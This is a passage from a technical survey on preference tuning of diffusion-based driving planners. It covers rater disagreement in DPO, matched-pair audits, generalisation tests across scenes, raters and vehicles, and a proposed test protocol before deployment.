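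Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the loss of variety in image models as a form of reward hacking.

### Raters who disagree

DPO fits a single score to all raters' labels. If 60% of raters would pass the parked van and 40% would wait, the Bradley-Terry model scores passing $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ higher than waiting. Suppose the reference planner does each half the time. With β = 1, the ideal tuned planner passes in 60% of samples, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it passes in 98%, and the minority's choice almost disappears. If raters with strong opposing views split evenly, both choices get the same score, as they would if every rater were indifferent.

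Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* that yes-or-no labels hide this variation. Their method, for image models, estimates the probability $p$ that people would choose the preferred image, then multiplies the argument of the sigmoid in the DPO loss by a factor proportional to $2p-1$. A pair with $p=0.5$ therefore has no influence, and the factor for a pair with $p=0.6$ is a quarter of the factor for a pair with $p=0.9$.

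This helps less with disagreement than it might seem. The probabilities come from the scores of a reward model, PickScore, and not from a count of people's votes. The loss for a 60–40 pair also still falls as the lead grows, so long training can turn a slight majority into a near-certainty. An alternative is to weight the loss for each possible label by its share of the votes:

$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

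This loss is lowest when $\sigma(u)=p$, so training doesn't push the planner's preference to be stronger than the raters' split. However, it requires several votes per pair, which most driving datasets lack, and it still produces one planner for everyone.

### Auditing a planner with matched pairs

A designer can test directly what a tuned planner has learned by comparing trajectories that differ in one feature:

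1. Measure how the preferred and rejected trajectories in the training pairs differ on average, for example in speed, gap, smoothness and distance from the recorded path. Any feature that usually goes with the preferred label is a suspect.
2. In scenes outside the training data, build pairs that differ in only one suspect feature. To change the speed, keep the path and alter the timing. To change the gap, shift the path sideways near the cyclist and keep the speed. Both versions must be drivable and of a kind the reference planner might produce.
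3. Calculate the difference in implicit reward between the two versions.
4. Generate many plans from the reference and tuned planners in the same scenes, and count how often each combination of features occurs.

For a diffusion planner, the difference in implicit reward between the two versions is approximately the argument of the sigmoid in the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the two versions replacing the preferred and rejected trajectories. The calculation should use the same noise for both versions and average the result over many noise levels and draws.

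The invented results below, with β = 1, show what an audit of the cyclist example might find. For simplicity, the implicit rewards come directly from the two sampling frequencies.

| Plan | Reference planner | Tuned planner | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, wide gap | 20% | 45% | 0.81 |
| Slow, narrow gap | 20% | 35% | 0.56 |
| Fast, wide gap | 20% | 8% | −0.92 |
| Fast, narrow gap | 40% | 12% | −1.20 |

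The tuned planner still ranks the original kind of pair correctly, scoring slow, wide trajectories 2.0 points above fast, narrow ones. But slowing down adds about 1.7 points at either gap, while widening the gap adds less than 0.3 at either speed, so the planner has mostly learned to go slowly. Tuning raised the share of samples that drive slowly from 40% to 80%, but the share that leave a wide gap rose only from 40% to 53%.

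Each measure compensates for a weakness of the other. Implicit reward can compare manoeuvres that are too rare to count in samples, but it depends on Diffusion-DPO's approximations. Sampling shows what the planner does, but even with 200 samples, the estimated frequency of a combination that occurs in 5% of plans has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the two disagree, the samples are better evidence of the planner's behaviour. Raters should also judge the matched pairs, because the audit shows only what the planner learned, and slowing down may be part of what they wanted.

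The papers on DriveDPO, VL-DPO, RoDiF, TORA and the planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* report driving scores, success rates or collisions, but no audit of this kind. One may exist for another DPO-tuned planner. Tien and colleagues did something similar for learned rewards. They calculated how each reward responded to small changes in each input, and found that the one for the reaching task favoured fast joint movement.

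## Testing whether the preference holds beyond the labelled cases

A planner can rank every labelled pair correctly, pass an audit with matched pairs, and still drive no better in situations nobody labelled. To detect this, a test has to change something that stayed the same during labelling. The table lists six such changes, roughly from easiest to hardest, with results for planners tuned on preference pairs.

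| Test | What changes | Results |
|---|---|---|
| New samples in labelled scenes | Only the starting noise | Few papers report this separately |
| New scenes of the same kind | The scene | DriveDPO improved on PDMS; the planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* stayed comfortable |
| New kinds of scene | The type of situation | TakeAD improved on hidden hazards; the planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* collided slightly more often than before tuning |
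| New raters | The judge | VL-DPO, with labels from Gemini, scored slightly higher with human raters |
| Closed-loop driving | Later states depend on the planner's own actions | TakeAD improved in simulation; DriveDPO has no comparison with an untuned version |
| Another vehicle or place | The vehicle, the roads or both | A robot walked and a car drove with tuned planners, but without a measured comparison with the untuned ones |

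The clearest measurement of how much of a gain carries over to new scenes comes from DIAL, which uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

### DIAL's eight driving intents

DIAL (Lu et al., May 2026) tunes MindVLA-U1, a flow-matching planner, on a reward derived from human ratings. It addresses a problem that also affects DPO. A planner that has imitated one recording per scene tends to generate the same manoeuvre every time. GRPO compares the rewards of the samples for a scene and divides the differences by their spread, so if all 16 samples yield at a junction, it magnifies tiny differences between them and the planner learns nothing about going first. A DPO preference pair made from two such samples would be just as uninformative.

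DIAL's first stage teaches the planner to follow one of eight intents: cruise, change lane to the left or right, turn left or right, make a U-turn, accelerate, or decelerate. Simple rules label each recorded trajectory by its displacement, change of heading, sideways shift and change of speed. During training, the planner sometimes receives a blank instead of the intent $c$, so it learns to predict a velocity $v$ with and without one. It then combines the two predictions:

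$$\hat v=v(x_t,\varnothing)+w\left[v(x_t,c)-v(x_t,\varnothing)\right],$$

where $\varnothing$ is the blank and a larger $w$ makes the plan follow the intent more strongly. When the planner drives, a small classifier chooses the intent.

To see what the planner can produce, Lu and colleagues generate $K$ plans per scene and count only the highest RFS. This best-of-$K$ score is an upper bound, because a car on the road doesn't have the raters' scores needed to pick the best plan. The human drivers' paths score 8.13. Four other planners, all trained by imitation on Waymo data, scored below that even at $K=128$. MindVLA-U1 with intents passed it at about $K=8$, and reached 9.14 at $K=128$ when the samples were spread equally over the eight intents. The comparison does not include MindVLA-U1 without intents, so some of the advantage may come from the planner rather than the intents.

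A high score for the best of many samples is also weak evidence of how well the car ordinarily drives. If one sample in 20 matches the top-rated trajectory, at least one of 128 samples will match it 99.9% of the time, but the car will still usually do something else. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which improves a diffusion planner without preference labels, calls this the sample-to-execution gap.

### Collapse under a single intent

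DIAL's second stage applies GRPO to 16 samples per scene, two for each intent. Lu and colleagues compared this with drawing all 16 from one intent, which they chose in four different ways. The planner scored 7.70 before the second stage.

| Intents in each group of samples | Best held-out RFS |
|---|---|
| All eight | 8.21 |
| One, at random | 7.99 |
| One, predicted by the classifier | 7.86 |
| One, matching the recorded trajectory | 7.78 |
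| One, matching the top-rated trajectory | 7.73 |

The last version used the raters' scores to choose the intent and still performed worst. Identifying the best manoeuvre apparently helps little if the planner never compares it with another.

All four single-intent versions then got worse. By the time DIAL reached its best score, they were 0.67 to 1.98 points behind it and below their own starting scores. In the version with predicted intents, the held-out score fell while the score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.16, so the training score alone would not have revealed the decline.

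The loss of variety shows in the distance between plans. The trajectories for the eight intents were on average 6.4 metres apart before reinforcement learning, and this fell to 4.2 metres in DIAL and 2.4 metres in the random-intent version. But distance alone doesn't guarantee useful variety, since the version that used the top-rated intent ended at 7.1 metres.

Lu and colleagues also measure variety by how much the best of 16 samples improves on a single sample. They report that this ranks the five versions exactly as held-out RFS does, but the two weakest versions are in the opposite order in their tables. DIAL's best of 16 also scores 6.54 here, well below the 8.21 it scores elsewhere with a single plan. Different sampling settings may explain the gap, but it makes the variety results harder to interpret.

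### Gains on new scenes

Lu and colleagues used 338 of the 438 rated driving sequences for reinforcement learning and held out the other 100. They trained four other planners on the same split, including ReCogDrive, a diffusion planner. The table shows how much reinforcement learning raised each planner's RFS.

| Planner | Gain on all 438 scenes | Gain on 100 held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.26 | 0.52 |
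| Curious-VLA | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| WAM-Flow | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| AutoVLA | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The first column mixes the 100 held-out scenes with the 338 training scenes, so it understates the gains on the training scenes. If the all-scene score is a plain average over sequences, DIAL gained about 1.48 points on the training scenes and Curious-VLA about 1.68. DIAL's gain on the held-out scenes was therefore roughly a third of its training gain, while Curious-VLA's was less than a tenth, even though Curious-VLA has the larger gain in the first column.

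Even the held-out gains are probably overstated. For each planner, Lu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest held-out score, so they used the same scenes to select the checkpoint and to test it. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.1, the highest score would be 0.15 points too high. The real checkpoints were tested on the same scenes and share much of their error, so the effect should be smaller, but it could account for the gains of WAM-Flow and AutoVLA and much of Curious-VLA's. DIAL's settings, such as two samples per intent, were also the ones that did best on these 100 scenes, but its gain is large enough that some of it is probably real.

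Waymo's hidden test set is a stricter check because the organisers do the scoring. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) lists a version of MindVLA-U1 with reinforcement learning at 7.87. That entry comes from the base model's paper and may not be DIAL. Seo and Joa's method freezes a flow-matching planner and adjusts how strongly its written reasoning affects the trajectory. It scored 8.30 on their held-out frames and 8.14 on the hidden set. They submitted the best of four versions, but the four averaged 8.29 on the held-out frames, so choosing the best explains only about 0.01 of the drop. Most of the drop probably reflects differences between the scenes.

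Overfitting can go completely undetected when a planner is tested on scenes from its training pairs. *To Route or to Adapt?* reports that an earlier version of its DPO study tested the planner on scenes that could also appear in those pairs. The later version split the 3,722 scenes before training, with 2,977 for training and 745 for validation. The validation scenes still helped decide when to stop training, so they were not an untouched test set. The tuned planner had no comfort violations in 500 of these scenes, compared with four before tuning, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

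NAVSIM has a fixed split of 1,192 training scenes and 136 test scenes, according to *ReflectDrive-2* (2026). Each scene is probably a whole recording that supplies many planning problems. DriveDPO's gain in PDMS was therefore measured on new scenes of the same kind as the training scenes.

### New kinds of scene

A better average score does not guarantee better driving in unusual situations. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a diffusion model that both plans for the car and generates dangerous traffic to test planners. A new design improved the planner's closed-loop score on nuPlan, but its score fell more than a competing planner's in the generated traffic.

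A planner's lead can also grow in harder scenes. *ExecDiffuser* averaged 85.6 across six nuPlan tests, 4.0 points above Zheng and colleagues' planner at 81.6. On InterPlan, a benchmark with more demanding interactions, both planners scored much lower, but the lead was 13.6 points (38.4 against 24.7). Neither paper concerns preference tuning, but they show that the average on familiar scenes is a poor guide to a change's effect in harder ones, which may be larger or smaller.

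Training on examples of a failure also makes the test that revealed it less useful for judging whether the planner generalises. When the DPO-tuned planner in *To Route or to Adapt?* collided with vehicles that cut in or braked, the researchers generated extra preference pairs from the same library of 54 scripted situations that they used for testing. Adding 162 pairs made collisions slightly more frequent in the cut-in and braking tests, while adding 500 made collisions less frequent in 31 of the 54 situations. The test scenes were new, but they came from the same situations as the extra training pairs, so the improvement does not show that the planner would handle a danger missing from the library.

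### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar inputs

Language-model researchers have tested generalisation more directly by training a separate reward model and a DPO model on the same labels, then checking how often each ranks unfamiliar pairs correctly.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model, using three language models and several sets of preference labels. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training source. On other sources, the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. Across five shifted settings, the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most, though it was about a percentage point more accurate than the separate model on some of the unfamiliar datasets.

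The difference affected further training when Lin and colleagues used each reward to label fresh answers for two more rounds of DPO. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. A planner that labels fresh trajectories with its own implicit reward could also improve less than one that uses a separate reward model.

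Newer results depend on the kind of change the model encounters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward on six language models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Guessing would give 50% in this table.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
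| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than a separate reward model when the meaning stayed similar but the wording changed, and as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to its adding up the probabilities of particular words. In a simpler experiment, they trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. When they reworded the sentences, the separate reward model ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

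A token planner might have a similar problem, because two paths a few centimetres apart can consist of different tokens. A diffusion planner receives coordinates, so its inputs for those paths remain similar. That could make it less vulnerable, but the language experiments cannot show whether it does. Results from image models give little reassurance, since Jiang and colleagues report that large-scale Diffusion-DPO often generalises poorly too.

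Another experiment by Razin and colleagues gives a reason to be cautious about relying on implicit rewards in audits. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model generated no correct routes. Similarly, a planner might rank leaving a wide gap above leaving a narrow one in every new scene, yet almost never leave a wide gap when it plans.

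### New raters

VL-DPO used Gemini as the judge in training and Waymo's human raters in testing. With DPO alone, RFS improved but displacement error got worse. The hidden Waymo test does not show whether a preference suits other people, because its ratings were collected in much the same way as the public ones.

Users also differ in what they want. TORA's 501 weight settings covered many trade-offs between predefined objectives, but a new passenger may care about something else. *RMGAP* (2026), a language benchmark built around diverse preferences, gives some idea of how hard it is to account for such differences. The implicit reward of one DPO model scored 55.4 out of 100 on average, while four separate reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models were trained differently, so the gap does not measure DPO's effect.

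A direct test would keep some raters out of the labelling and later ask them to choose between tuned and untuned plans without knowing which is which. Their rate of agreement with the training raters is a reasonable limit on how closely the planner can be expected to match their choices. In Seneviratne and colleagues' navigation data, two annotators agreed on 79% of comparisons, so a planner whose ranking matched a new rater's choices about that often would predict them as well as another person.

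### Closed-loop driving

Once a planner controls the car, its actions can lead to situations absent from the recordings. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, reports that learned planners did best in open-loop tests, while a simple car-following rule scored highest in closed loop. The simulated traffic followed a similar rule, which may have raised that rule's closed-loop score.

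Gains from tuning are often small at this stage. In *DriveAnchor* (2026), tuning a flow-matching planner on a reward added a net 215 passes in 21,082 closed-loop cases, or about 1%. At that rate, 300 scenes would yield about three extra passes. Seo and Joa's method raised the number of passes from 252 to 262 out of 300, with one run per scene. If that gain came from 20 scenes improving and 10 getting worse, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

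*Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of diffusion planners, found no clear improvement, because the closed-loop gains were no larger than the differences between random seeds. The study tuned planners on closed-loop safety, efficiency, comfort and real-time performance, using two software systems with different sensors and planners. It covered eight operational design domains (the places and conditions in which a system is supposed to work), though another version of the abstract mentions four. An ICML 2026 workshop accepted the paper.

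The study's rewards came from driving outcomes, not human preferences, so it does not show that DPO would fail. But it does make small closed-loop gains from a single training run hard to trust.

Li and colleagues also found a problem with pass-or-fail safety scores when they built a differentiable copy of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The more exactly the copy reproduced the pass-or-fail terms, the less useful its gradient became. A plan that misses a pedestrian by one centimetre and one that misses by a metre can both pass, and the score then gives no direction for improvement. DPO can do without this gradient because it uses only a ranking of the two plans, which requires either different scores or a judge who can break the tie.

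Closed-loop tests also need more than one controller for turning plans into motion, because a gain can depend on the controller used, as it did for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive.

### Another vehicle or place

In a new city, a planner's trajectories can look better while its driving gets worse. *To Route or to Adapt?* fine-tuned a diffusion planner on three nuPlan cities by imitation, without DPO, and tested it in the fourth. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the average maximum sideways displacement of its plans fell from 8.6 to 5.6 metres, which looked like an improvement. But its closed-loop score dropped from 0.858 to 0.598, and it stayed within the drivable area in 76% of cases instead of 97%. Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities, clearly in three.

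The displacement measure is part of the problem because it compares the plan with the direction of the starting lane, not with the correct route. As a result, two methods for adapting the planner to new places in Japan had low displacement even though one produced nearly the same plan in every scene and the other moved the car only 12 metres in eight seconds.

Adapting a planner to a new place can also worsen its driving in the old ones. Reward tuning on 20 scenes from a new district reduced displacement there, but increased the total displacement over the four original sites by 17 to 38 metres in versions without protection against forgetting. Mixing in 200 scenes from the original sites limited the increase to about 1 metre. DPO on pairs from one city may need a similar precaution.

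Road tests need their own checks. During a second run on a real vehicle, a reward-tuned version of the planner crept 72 metres at no more than 0.23 metres per second and then stopped, with no safety or comfort violations recorded. The researchers then added a check for recordings in which the average speed is below 0.5 metres per second and the vehicle is stationary in at least 95% of frames.

Tests beyond the labelled cases are rare in this field. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several leading diffusion planners and notes that all were tested on recorded data or in simple simulators, not in production driving software with real-time limits.

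Seo and Joa moved a planner to another vehicle. They converted Waymo's camera images to suit a planner trained with different cameras, then converted the planner's plans to suit Waymo's car. The hidden-test score of 8.14 shows that this can work in open loop. A preference about clearance could still fail to carry over if the new vehicle is wider.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) is a good example of testing across benchmarks. Its flow-matching planner, trained only by imitation, used the same weights on six benchmarks and performed about as well as the best comparable planner on each. According to KE:SAI, most other fully open driving models use only one benchmark or need separate weights for each. The training was designed to prevent two shortcuts: steering towards navigation points even when they lie off the road, and keeping the current speed instead of reacting to traffic.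 Preference tuning could bring either shortcut back, and tuning separately for each benchmark could hide it.

### A test protocol

The following protocol addresses the failures above. The numbers are starting points, not established standards.

1. **Split the data before making pairs.** Divide whole recordings, not frames or pairs, into training, selection and final test sets. Keep back at least one kind of scene, one place and a group of raters. Use the selection set to choose β, the anchor and the checkpoint, and use the final test set once.
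2. **Train the right comparisons.** From the same reference planner, train one version with DPO, one that only imitates the preferred trajectories, and one with DPO on randomly shuffled labels. Give all three the same number of updates. The shuffled version shows how much of the change comes from training on the trajectories at all.
3. **Repeat the training with at least five seeds.** Suppose the gains over the reference planner are 1.2, −0.3, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.3 points. The average is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.9, so the planner may not have improved.
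4. **Measure behaviour that the labels omit.** Include speed, progress, clearance, lane direction, heading jitter and the variety of manoeuvres, and run the matched-pair audit. Check traffic lights too. The planner in *AXE* (2026), which chooses from fixed trajectories and learns by reinforcement learning, can drive through a red light because its labels contain no traffic-light information.
5. **Run the planner in closed loop.** Use both recorded and reactive traffic, and at least two ways of executing the plan. Run the reference planner in the same scenes and count changes in both directions, because ten new passes can hide five new collisions. Even 300 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 1%.
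6. **Move to the vehicle in stages.** Start on a closed course with a safety driver, alternate between the tuned and reference planners on the same route, and record takeovers and stalls as well as comfort.

Any of these results should stop deployment until someone has found and fixed the cause:

- The tuned planner has more collisions or road departures than the reference planner in any important kind of scene, or the test is too small to rule out an unacceptable increase.
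- The gain disappears on the final test set, or lies within the variation between seeds.
- The gain depends on one controller or one traffic model.
- The score improves, but raters who did not supply the labels prefer the reference planner's driving.
- The planner stalls, produces nearly the same plan in different scenes, or breaks a traffic rule that the score ignores.
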